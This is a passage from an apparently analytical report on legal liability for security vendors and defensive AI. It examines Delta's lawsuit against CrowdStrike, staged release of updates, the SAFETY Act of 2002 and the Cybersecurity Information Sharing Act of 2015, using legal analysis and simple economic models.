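In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let most of Delta's case go ahead. The claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived, along with a narrower fraud claim over CrowdStrike's promise not to install an unauthorised "back door". Delta had withdrawn its product defect and deceptive practices claims. On gross negligence, Ellerbe cited the argument about testing on one computer and the public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". But AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer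 Outage* reports that she was applying what she called the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, under which a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

The contract may cap any damages Delta wins, but that depends on whether Delta can prove gross negligence or fraud, and the ruling did not decide either question. Some coverage still treated the ruling as a defeat for Delta, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* took it to suggest that the contract would cap any damages. CrowdStrike last described the case in detail in its report for the quarter to April 2026, when the two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery.

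Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight diligence, meaning the care that even an inattentive person with common sense would take. CrowdStrike can point to its test cases, stress test and validator, and to the earlier rules that had worked. Delta can answer that none of these involved running the file itself, which would have taken little time or money. Delta's answer seems strong to me, but courts do not often find gross negligence where a company had a real testing process that failed.

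Even a small chance of such a finding can greatly increase a vendor's expected liability. If CrowdStrike owes $10 million under the cap and $500 million without it, a 10% chance of losing the cap raises its expected payment to $59 million, about 12% of Delta's net loss. Most of that expected payment would come from the exception. The exception also acts as something like an entry condition for the cap, although a very lax one, since a vendor needs to show only a minimum of care to keep its protection.

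The suit also shows that disclosure carries legal risk. CrowdStrike published its analysis 18 days after the outage, and Delta's complaint quotes it as an admission that the company should have released the file in stages. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, but they do not reliably protect a published account of what went wrong. CrowdStrike probably published anyway because customers were demanding an explanation. A vendor with a less visible fault would face the legal risk with much less pressure to explain.

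### Passengers and shareholders

Airline passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled had never agreed to CrowdStrike's liability cap. They sued for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) explained in a press release that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law, overrides state-law claims related to airline services. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Congress passed the act in 1978 to keep states from regulating airlines, but here it protected a software vendor that had done nothing to qualify for protection. The act would not block claims by hospital patients.

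Shareholders filed a class action on July 30, 2024, over allegedly false statements, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's accounts. Other investors sued the company's directors and officers on its behalf. Courts dismissed those suits in March and April 2026, and by then CrowdStrike no longer listed the class action among its pending cases.

Government agencies have been slow to act against CrowdStrike. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information about the outage and about how it reported revenue from certain customers. The Transportation Department instead investigated Delta's handling of the disruption and closed that inquiry in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

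### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike's analysis matched each weakness with a repair.

| Weakness | Repair | Timing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule type listed more inputs than the sensor supplied | The build tools check that the numbers match | Written July 19, in use July 27 |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the length first | Added July 25, due to reach customers by August 9 |
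| Tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests use a specific value in every field | Done by August 6 |
| The validator approved the faulty rule | The validator compares each rule with the inputs actually supplied | Due August 19 |
| Rules went to all customers at once | Rules go out in stages, with monitoring between them, and customers can choose when to receive them | In place by August 6 |

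The company also hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process.

Delta's settings had not protected it because CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the sensor software but gave them control over rule files only after the outage, in the last repair. A careful buyer might have believed it controlled all updates when it controlled only some.

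In 2025 Microsoft began to require security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor each stage. It also started working with them on a way to run security tools outside the kernel, where a fault would be less likely to crash the machine. Microsoft can impose the requirement because vendors need its cooperation to work closely with Windows. The requirement resembles the entry condition of a safe harbour, but vendors that meet it get access to Windows rather than protection from lawsuits.

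### Lawsuits, reputation or customers

CrowdStrike's share price fell 11% on the day of the outage and by more than a third within two weeks, which cut the company's value by about $30 billion. The share price had recovered by the end of the year. In November 2026 the investment site 24/7 Wall St. put CrowdStrike's value at about $235 billion, nearly three times what it was before the outage.

CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the months after the outage, though it offered them discounts, extra products and longer subscriptions, and new sales took longer to close. In the quarter to October 2026 it added a record $419 million in annual recurring revenue, 58% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Falcon spread widely without a statutory safe harbour, but we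 can't tell whether CrowdStrike would have sold it so widely, or at the same price, without the contractual cap on its liability.

The order of events suggests that the lawsuits themselves did not cause the repairs. CrowdStrike wrote the first repair on the day of the outage and had added the missing length check before the shareholders sued. Delta sued in October, when all the repairs in the table were complete or due. But CrowdStrike's lawyers would have expected lawsuits within hours of the outage, and the prospect of a gross negligence claim would have given the company good reason to fix the fault quickly.

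CrowdStrike's market value fell by about five times Parametrix's estimate of Fortune 500 losses, so reputation looks like a stronger incentive than liability. But investors were probably reacting to the risk of lawsuits as well as the risk of losing customers, and the share price alone doesn't show how much each mattered. Pressure from Microsoft further complicates the comparison.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike had a reputation to protect and some exposure to gross negligence claims, but these pressures did not make it release its rules in stages. It also had warnings. In its complaint, Delta points out that CrowdStrike's chief executive was chief technology officer of McAfee in 2010, when a faulty McAfee antivirus update disabled Windows XP machines worldwide, and that a CrowdStrike update caused similar trouble on Linux a few months before July 2024. The chief executive of SentinelOne,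 a competitor with an interest in criticising CrowdStrike, described gradual release as a basic expectation in the industry.

CrowdStrike probably thought its existing tests were good enough, like the optimistic vendor in the economic model. Customers could not correct the mistake because they did not know how the company released its rule files. The market punished the failure severely, but only after the damage was done. Stricter liability might not have helped either if the company was simply wrong about the risk, but a requirement to release rule files in stages would have worked whatever the company believed.

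### Patching at the speed of AI

AI tools now find many more flaws, and organisations hurry to patch them before attackers can use them. A string of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether this hurry was already breaking things. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
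|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft said that AI was not the cause |
| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which halted flights nationwide for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
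| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency. The director of national intelligence blamed security patches |

Officials have linked only the NSA outage to the rush to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. AI had helped to find those flaws, and the repairs also caused some smaller outages and delays elsewhere. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the November outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Several outages followed some kind of update, but ordinary updates broke systems long before AI was finding flaws.

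The PHP case also shows a limit to what vendor liability can do. PHP is free, open-source software, and each organisation decides when to install a patch. A safe harbour for vendors of defensive AI would not have made the NSA any more careful.

Still, a rough calculation shows why faster patching makes staged release more valuable. Suppose a vendor updates 1 million machines, one update in 1,000 crashes every machine that receives it, and each crashed machine costs its owner $600. (Dividing Parametrix's $5.4 billion by 8.5 million machines gives about $635, which is probably low because many of the machines did not belong to Fortune 500 companies.) If the vendor sends each update to every machine at once, the expected loss per update is $600,000. If it sends the update to 1% of machines first and stops when they crash, the expected loss falls to $6,000.

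The vendor saves $594,000 per update by pausing. That is about $59 million at 100 updates a year and $594 million at 1,000. If hurried work doubles the chance of a fault, these savings double.

Faster attackers weaken the case for a pause, because the other 99% of machines stay exposed while it lasts. In this example the pause is worthwhile if it adds less than about $0.60 per waiting machine in expected losses from attacks. An hour's delay could cost more than that if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, while a day's delay would be reasonable for a minor one. Shortening the pause is usually the sensible response, since a fault like CrowdStrike's appears almost immediately. A pause of an hour or a day would not have exposed Microsoft's defect, which lay dormant for months. Faults of that kind need better tests and a quick way to undo the change.

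A vendor protected by a cap has little financial reason to get this balance right. Concern for its reputation probably makes it more cautious, because customers blame it for a crash at once but may never learn that a delayed patch let an intruder in. Competition to offer the fastest protection has the opposite effect, and Delta alleges that it led CrowdStrike to cut corners. Legislators could partly address this by making staged release a condition of any safe harbour, with a shorter schedule for flaws under active attack. Auditors could check compliance far more easily than they could judge the quality of the vendor's tests, because its release logs show when each batch of machines received an update.

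## The SAFETY Act of 2002: protection for sellers of approved security technology

CrowdStrike's contracts limited claims by its customers but not by third parties. The Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, known as the SAFETY Act, lets a company ask the US government for protection against both kinds of claim. It is the closest American precedent for shielding vendors of defensive AI from liability.

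Congress passed the Act 14 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when airlines and security companies faced lawsuits from victims. Companies that made detectors, screening equipment and similar products feared that a single missed attack could bankrupt them. According to *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008), an assessment on a White House website, worries about liability insurance were keeping some military technology out of civilian use, and potential customers had similar fears. As evidence of the risk, it cited a 2005 judgment over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which it put at $2 billion. New York's highest court overturned that verdict in 2011.

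### Applying for protection

A seller applies for protection to an office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) lists seven criteria, including whether the technology has proved useful, how much liability the seller could face, and how much risk the public would face without the technology. The criterion that matters especially for adoption is a "substantial likelihood" that nobody will deploy the technology without the Act's protection. But DHS explained in its *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) that applicants need not meet every criterion and that it may weigh them as it sees fit, so it can protect a product that is already selling well.

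The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, runs the reviews. Itle's *Countering Terrorism One Technology at a Time* describes how the institute's experts score an application. They assess a product from its engineering designs, laboratory tests, field performance and manuals, and a service from how the company develops and delivers it, how it trains its staff and the results of its past work. Analysts also survey customers and estimate the seller's liability. Each application goes through at least three technical evaluations and two economic ones.

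Reviewers ask for some of the figures that a buyer of defensive AI would want. For a detector, DHS's *FAQs* mention the probability of detection and the false alarm rate, measured in a realistic setting. But the office does not take product samples, and a lack of scientific studies does not by itself disqualify an application. Reviewers mostly judge evidence that the seller has chosen to submit.

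DHS normally takes up to 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide. Its *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that the basic application takes an applicant 80 hours and that applying for the higher level of protection takes another 40. At the assumed rate of $100 an hour, the two applications together cost $12,000, not counting the cost of testing.

| Level | What the seller must show | Protection | Length |
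|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental Testing and Evaluation Designation | Promise, and a plan for collecting the missing evidence | Similar to Designation, but only for attacks during the approval period. DHS can withdraw it at any time | Usually no more than 36 months |
| Designation | Effectiveness in operational tests or past use | Damages capped at the insurance DHS requires | Normally five years, renewable |
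| Certification | Also that the technology will work as intended, matches its specifications and is safe | The cap, plus a presumption that the government contractor defence applies | Runs with the Designation |

The products that DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists for mid-2025 have approvals of about three to seven years. The protection can last much longer, because anything a customer installs during a full approval stays protected as long as it is in use.

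### What approval is worth in court

After a terrorist attack, Designation moves claims about the technology into federal court and rules out punitive damages. Victims can recover for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt. Courts must subtract any compensation that victims can get elsewhere, such as from their own insurance.

The seller's total liability cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry. DHS sets the amount case by case and may not require more than the seller can buy on the world market while keeping the product affordable. If DHS required $50 million of cover and an attack led to $1 billion in valid claims against the seller, victims would share $50 million, or 5% of their claims.

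An insurer would pay that $50 million, so the seller's financial reason to test would have to come from its premium. Lawyers writing for property investors in AFIRE (2024) say that, anecdotally, approved companies may pay lower premiums. But a cap reduces what the insurer could lose even if the product is no safer, so a lower premium does not necessarily reward testing.

Certification goes further by making the government contractor defence available to the seller. That defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Court reasoned that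 the government had chosen the design.

The SAFETY Act extends this defence to companies that design products to their own specifications and may never sell to the government. Courts must presume that the defence applies, and a plaintiff can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS during the review. DHS's rule requires "clear and convincing" evidence of this, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

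Gross negligence, which could remove CrowdStrike's contractual cap, therefore does not remove a seller's protection if the seller was honest with DHS. The exception also does not cover anything the seller does after the review. DHS reads the defence as barring claims that a seller failed to warn customers of a danger, which are the claims that most directly punish a company for keeping quiet about a fault. If a certified vendor discovered a serious weakness in its tool a year after approval and told nobody, victims of a later terrorist attack would have great difficulty suing it.

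The statute lists no fraud exception to the Designation cap. No court has ruled on whether the cap would still apply if a company had lied to get it.

### The declaration that has never come

This protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an event was an "act of terrorism". Under the Act's broad definition, the event must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States and use methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition does not require a political motive, and DHS has said that it covers financial harm and that cyberterrorism can qualify. A ransomware attack on many hospitals might well fit.

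No Secretary of Homeland Security is publicly known to have declared an act of terrorism under the SAFETY Act, and without a declaration an approved seller is as exposed to liability as any other seller. The CrowdStrike outage could not have qualified because it was not an attack. Most other ways a defensive tool can do harm, such as a bad patch or a blocked payment server, are also not attacks, so they would not qualify either.

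This limits how much the Act could have weakened sellers' incentives, because sellers who consider a declaration very unlikely still expect ordinary liability for almost every failure. It also makes the adoption figures harder to interpret, since companies have spent two decades applying for protection that none of them has been able to use.

### Approvals and adoption

DHS had expected 1,000 applications to the programme, but by May 2004 it had received 19 full ones and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). By February 2005 it had approved only six technologies. New management and simpler procedures then cut the average processing time from 163 days in the 2006 fiscal year to 113 in 2007, while applications rose from 104 to 170. Itle counted 934 approvals out of several thousand applications in the first 14 years. The number of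 approvals has since passed 1,000, according to HSToday.

Many recent approvals cover security programmes at stadiums and office towers, such as Philadelphia's football stadium and One World Trade Center. DHS did not certify a cybersecurity firm's products until April 2015, when it approved two from FireEye, whose main engine ran suspicious files in isolated virtual machines to see what the files did. SC Media's *FireEye first cybersecurity firm awarded DHS SAFETY Act certification* reported that the approval, valid until April 2020, would also protect FireEye's customers from claims that its products had failed to stop an act of cyberterrorism.

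Brian Finch, the Pillsbury lawyer who led FireEye's application, called the certification a "marketing tool" (Pillsbury, 2015). He added that if shareholders later complained about a breach, a company could point out that it had bought a product vetted by DHS. FireEye had been a listed company since 2013, so the Act did not bring its products to market. Any extra sales probably came from buyers treating the government's approval as a sign of quality, although DHS's *FAQs* state that approval is not an endorsement.

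The number of approvals shows how many sellers wanted protection, but not how many products would have stayed off the market without it. Finding that out would require comparing approved products with similar ones whose sellers did not apply, and no such study appears to exist. The Act may have mattered more for untested equipment than for FireEye. In fiscal year 2007, DHS counted 21 approvals of technologies it considered new or still in development, but that count doesn't show what their sellers would have done without protection either.

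### MGM and the Las Vegas shooting

The one serious attempt to use the Act in court came from a customer, MGM. On October 1, 2017, a gunman in its Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a concert across the street, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. In July 2018, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018), MGM sued more than 1,000 victims who had sued it or threatened to, asking federal judges to declare that it was not liable to them.

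MGM had no approval of its own and relied on that of its security contractor, Contemporary Services Corporation (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). DHS reads the Act as allowing victims to sue only the seller of an approved technology, because customers would otherwise pass claims against them back to the seller. MGM argued that this barred every claim against it, since it was the contractor's customer.

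The missing declaration was the weak point in MGM's case. MGM's complaint described the shooting as "mass violence", a term the statute does not use. Finch, who had won FireEye its certification, told the ABA Journal that MGM was reading the Act too broadly (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*).

No court decided the question. MGM agreed to settle in October 2019, and a Nevada judge approved the $800 million settlement a year later. MGM admitted no liability and paid $49 million, while its insurers paid $751 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020).

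If MGM had won, the victims could have sued only the contractor, whose certification would probably have defeated those claims too. MGM would have escaped liability for its own decisions about hotel security, which no DHS reviewer had examined. The same reading of the Act would protect an organisation that runs an approved defensive agent, so a careless hospital could rely on the vendor's approval without having met any condition itself.

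### Did the review make sellers test more?

The argument that the Act led sellers to test more rests mainly on the opinions of people who work with the programme. Lawyers writing in AFIRE argue that defending a security programme to DHS experts may lead a company to improve it. This is plausible, since a seller with no figures for missed detections has to produce some evidence. DHS has also noticed a growing number of applications with too little information to judge whether the technology works, which suggests that some sellers had not tested it, or at least had not documented the tests, before they applied.

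Nobody seems to have measured whether the Act has made approved products better or worse. The 2008 assessment gave the programme the top rating, "Effective", but it measured applications, approvals, outreach events, processing time and cost, not product quality. Outside reviews by the Homeland Security Institute, the insurance broker Marsh and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton covered how DHS handled applications and set insurance levels. A useful audit would compare a product's test results before and after its application, or with those of similar products whose sellers never applied.

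Outsiders would struggle to carry out such an audit. DHS treats applications as confidential, including the fact that a company applied, and it resists freedom of information requests for their contents. The public sees a short description of each approved product, without its detection rate or known weaknesses. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps weaknesses from attackers, and companies might not apply without it. But it also means that buyers learn little more from the review of the seller's evidence than whether the product was approved.

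### Approving a model that keeps changing

Under DHS's interim rule, approval ended automatically if a seller made a change that could significantly reduce the product's safety or effectiveness, unless the seller reported the change and DHS approved it. Companies objected that after an attack, lawyers could search years of routine changes for one that had cancelled the protection.

The final rule of 2006 removed automatic termination. A seller must now report only changes that take the product outside the scope of its approval, and if DHS does not respond to a report, the changed product is protected. Sellers rarely file these reports. DHS estimates that it receives about 20 a year. It approved about 72 technologies a year between 2012 and 2016. If each approval lasts five years, roughly 360 are in force at once, which works out to about one report per product every 18 years.

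That pace may suit metal detectors and stadium guards, but a vendor that updates an AI model every four weeks would release 65 versions during a five-year approval. If DHS took 90 days to review each one, as it does for a complete application, the vendor would release three newer versions before each review ended. If the updates counted as routine, DHS would examine only one of the 65 versions.

DHS already approves products that use AI, such as IntelliSee, a deep-learning system that looks for guns in security video. That approval, granted in November 2025, lasts until January 2031. A retrained version that missed twice as many guns would still match the official description. DHS's *FAQs* tell sellers to report significant changes in a product's functionality or capability, which arguably covers such a version, but the seller is the first to judge whether a change is significant. CrowdStrike's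 faulty rule file would have been even less likely to prompt a report, because it changed no code.

DHS's treatment of services is a better model. DHS approves a service based on a documented, repeatable process that it expects to remain effective in future deployments, and it could approve an AI vendor's release process in the same way. Every new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests with planted flaws, go first to a small group of customers, and come with a quick way to undo the update. Any version that skipped a step would fall outside the approval. This would work only if somebody outside the company checked the release records, since the present rules rely on the seller to report.

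The developmental level is also useful for AI because it has a short term, restricts where the seller may deploy the product and lets DHS withdraw protection if safety concerns arise. DHS granted it to ROC Watch, an AI video-analysis platform, in July 2026. ROC (2026), the vendor, announced that the approval further established its platform as "trusted", although this level is for products that still need more evidence of effectiveness. A buyer unfamiliar with the levels could easily mistake permission to continue testing for a finding that the product works.

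### Proposals for defensive AI

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has proposed a safe harbour for a different problem. Lee (2025) argues in *From Asymmetry to Parity* that privacy and AI regulations slow down defenders while attackers ignore them. He worries that a security team might delay its response to an attack because it is unsure whether it may combine login records from three continents.

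In *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense*, Lee proposes that industry bodies turn their existing methods for anonymising threat data and securing AI training into a certification standard. Only companies whose AI defences met the standard would get the safe harbour. Lawmakers would write narrow, auditable exceptions for cybersecurity into privacy law and renew existing American protection for sharing threat data. Regulators would supervise trials of AI detection tools, with full logging, and turn what worked into rules. Lee also wants the United States and the European Union to agree on what counts as a legitimate security purpose.

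Lee relies largely on accounts from security teams, such as analysts who stopped hunting an intruder to check data-transfer agreements. These accounts are credible, but they don't show how often the law itself, rather than a cautious legal department, caused the delay. The preamble to European privacy law already recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, and Lee wants this recognition moved into the binding text. That would reduce uncertainty but not change the separate rules on sending data outside the EU, which cause some of the delays he describes.

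The standard also has problems. Industry would write the conditions for its own protection and could make the certificate easy to obtain. Lee's five steps leave open who would issue certificates, whether a company could lose one, and who would compensate people whose data a certified tool leaked. The standard would cover how companies handle data, so it would do little to reduce missed attacks or faulty patches. The EU's AI Act has a more cautious version of the supervised trials Lee wants. Under the Act, a company that follows the agreed trial plan in good faith avoids regulatory fines but must still pay for any damage it causes.

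Proposals made in Washington in 2026 would limit liability without the SAFETY Act's review. In November the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Some senators have proposed a telecommunications security bill that would limit liability and state enforcement. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that AI is already uncovering flaws at an alarming rate and that such a law could make things much worse.

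Extending the SAFETY Act directly to defensive AI would require changing the event that triggers its protection. A House bill introduced in 2013 would have let the Secretary of Homeland Security apply the Act to a "qualifying cyber incident" as well as to terrorism, but Congress never enacted that change. Such a change would make the protection far more valuable to vendors of defensive AI, but also far more likely to reduce testing.

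In the economic model, the vendor with a 10% baseline liability spends $0.73 million on testing. Suppose Certification removed all of its liability for declared events. If terrorism accounted for 1% of the harm from its failures, the vendor would cut its testing budget by only about $6,000. If a wider trigger covered 80% of the harm, it would cut that budget to $0.18 million, and its tool's failure rate would rise from 11.5% to about 17%. DHS would then have to make up for the lost testing by requiring proper tests of every major release. DHS now expects about 130 new applications for Designation a year and seldom hears from a seller again until renewal.

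## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects certain activities, whoever carries them out. It requires no application or review, unlike the SAFETY Act, under which DHS reviews a product before protecting its seller. Lawyers call the 2015 law CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of DHS also abbreviated CISA.

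Congress wanted companies to warn each other and the government about attacks. But companies worried that monitoring network traffic could break privacy and wiretapping laws, that sharing information with competitors could look like collusion, and that regulators or journalists could obtain anything companies told the government.

### Three permissions and two shields

The Act allows private companies and non-profits to do three things for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the U.S. Code. They may monitor their own computer systems, and other people's with written consent. They may operate defensive measures on the same terms. They may also share threat information and defensive measures with each other and the government, or receive them.

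The Act's protection from lawsuits is in a separate provision of the U.S. Code, and it covers only two of the three:

| Activity | Permitted | Suits barred | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring systems and the data on them | Yes | Yes | Written consent if the system belongs to someone else |
| Sharing or receiving threat indicators and defensive measures | Yes | Yes | Remove known personal data from indicators. Anything sent to the government must go through an approved channel |
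| Operating a defensive measure | Yes | No | Written consent if the system belongs to someone else |

The Act gives companies full immunity for monitoring and sharing if they follow its rules. Courts must "promptly" dismiss lawsuits over these activities, with no exception for gross negligence. Companies that exchange threat information are also exempt from antitrust law, but the exemption does not cover prices, customer lists or business plans.

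Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, including information about methods of attack, security vulnerabilities and the harm an incident caused. A vendor that warned its competitors about a weakness in its own detection tool would therefore probably be sharing an indicator.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. In a report of a phishing email, the company could keep the attacker's address but should usually remove the name of the employee who clicked on the link. It can review each indicator itself or use software configured to remove such information. Either way, the duty covers only information that the company knows to be personal when it shares the indicator. This test is fairly lenient, because a company that shares thousands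 of records a minute through an automated filter knows very little about any one of them. Still, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal data in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

### A tool that acts

Suppose a hospital gives a vendor written consent to run an AI agent on its network. The agent reads traffic logs, which is monitoring, so the Act protects the vendor from lawsuits over it. The agent then detects a suspicious server and sends the server's address to the vendor's other customers, which the Act also protects. Finally, it disconnects a machine that it has wrongly flagged as taken over by an intruder, and the hospital loses access to its scans for a day. The Act permits the disconnection as a defensive measure, but its immunity does not cover it.

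The permission should still defeat a claim that blocking the traffic was itself illegal, for instance under a wiretapping law, and the Act also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it permits. But an injured patient would claim that the agent acted carelessly. Like a driving licence, which doesn't excuse a crash, the Act's permission probably doesn't excuse carelessness.

The omission looks deliberate, since Congress listed three activities in one provision and only two in the other. Some summaries of the Act nevertheless miss it. The Congressional Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities the Act protects from liability, and the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) includes the deployment of defensive measures. A vendor that relied on either summary could overestimate its protection when its AI agent acts against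 a threat rather than only reporting it.

Some actions fall outside the Act's permission to use defensive measures. The Act defines a defensive measure as anything applied to a system that "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, which includes a firewall rule, a patch and an order to shut down a server. The definition excludes a measure that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented. The Act would therefore not cover an agent that pursued an intruder into a stranger's server, or a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. Harm to the hospital's own machines does not trigger the exclusion, because the hospital agreed to the measure.

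### Faulty products and careless networks

The Act does not require companies to test anything, and it gives no general protection to those that don't. A customer can still sue a vendor whose tool misses an obvious attack, and patients can still sue a hospital over a breach if it never changed its default passwords. The Act also leaves contracts unchanged, so liability caps and performance promises still apply.

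Warnings are a harder case because the Act leaves existing duties in place. Receiving an indicator does not create a new duty to warn anyone or act on it, but a patient could still argue that a careful hospital would have acted on the warning it received.

A vendor could try to stretch the Act's immunity to cover a faulty update. The statute defines sharing to include "providing" and "disseminating", and it counts a detection signature as a defensive measure. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file was much like a signature, and the company disseminated it to millions of machines, so it might have argued that the Act barred every suit over the file.

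The argument is not frivolous, but it would probably fail. Delta is complaining about what the file did when it ran on Delta's computers, which is closer to operating a measure than to sharing one. Delta also says it never agreed to receive the update, and a measure that disables a system without its owner's consent is outside the definition. Protecting every security update would also make the omission of the third immunity pointless, because vendors usually deliver their measures electronically. If a court accepted the argument, the Act would give vendors unconditional immunity for bad updates, and based on the earlier model, they would probably test much less.

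On the ordinary reading, the Act should have almost no effect on testing. The suits it bars arise from monitoring traffic and sharing information, and a vendor faces them whether or not its tool works, so they are a fixed cost of being in the business. In the economic model, the vendor with a 10% baseline liability spends $0.73 million on testing and has a total expected cost of $2.46 million. If privacy suits added $1 million, its total would rise to $3.46 million, but it would still spend $0.73 million on testing, because another dollar of testing would save no more than before. Removing those suits does make it cheaper to enter the market.

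The Act might have small indirect effects. Shared indicators give vendors new attacks to test against, which makes each dollar of testing more productive. Vendors could also come to rely on what others find. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

The Act protects the sharing of information about attacks and about weaknesses that attackers could use, but a patch that crashes machines when no attacker is involved is usually neither. A vendor that published an honest account of such a failure, as CrowdStrike did, would get no protection for it. The government also may not require sharing, or make a contract or access to its own threat data depend on it, so legislators gave up the option of requiring disclosure in return for protection.

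### The evidence on sharing

Companies give up nothing to get this protection, so the main case for the Act is that it leads them to share more. The most public measure of this sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme run by the cybersecurity agency. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to the government's, and the two servers exchange indicators automatically.

In September 2024 the DHS inspector general reported that the programme had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators it carried fell by 93%. Indicators per participant therefore fell by about 84%, which suggests a few large contributors had supplied most of the indicators. The inspector general traced much of the drop to one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system. The audit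 also criticised the cybersecurity agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

A second audit, in September 2025, found a recovery, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. It also found that the agency had not decided what would happen to the programme if the Act expired.

Companies had the same legal protection throughout the fall and the recovery, so something else caused both. The protection may still be useful. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the indicators in the programme come from government agencies, which never needed immunity from private lawsuits. Companies also share a great deal through industry groups and commercial services, and no public count covers those channels. Finding out whether the Act works would require a monthly count of what companies send to each other, starting before 2015.

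Such a count would still not measure the quality of the information. A million malicious addresses that everyone already blocks are less useful than a clear description of one new attack technique, which could protect a whole industry.

### The lapse of 2025

The Act was due to last ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not restore it until November 12, so for 43 days companies had to decide whether to share threat information without its protections. The lapse should have been a good natural experiment in how much those protections affect sharing.

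Before the lapse, one estimate circulating in Washington was that information sharing could fall by 80% or more. The Congressional Research Service later warned that without the Act's explicit permissions, the market for providing cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse". But security companies kept selling their services during the lapse. This is unsurprising, because the industry was already large before 2015 and a customer's contractual consent answers many of the legal objections to monitoring its network.

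No published measurement shows whether sharing changed after the law lapsed. In its May 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that companies "may be less willing" to share without protection, and it gave no figures from the lapse. The best available evidence is the impression of Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

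Daniel's account is plausible, but he mostly sees companies that had already joined a sharing group, signed its agreements and built the connections. They are the least likely to stop sharing because of a short gap in the law. A hospital still deciding whether to join would be more easily deterred, and its absence would not show up in anyone's figures.

Even good data would have been hard to interpret, because the lapse began on the same day as a federal government shutdown that sent many of the cybersecurity agency's staff home. Either event could have caused a fall in reports to the government. Most companies also expected Congress to renew the Act, and a company that expected renewal within weeks had little reason to rewrite its procedures. U.S. Code provisions kept the protection in force for anything done before the expiry date, and Senator Gary Peters of Michigan introduced a bill to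 cover the gap retroactively.

The lapse therefore weakens the most alarming predictions, at least for the short term. It provides little evidence about a permanent expiry, after which lawyers would review each sharing agreement as it came up for renewal.

### Short extensions and a Senate standoff

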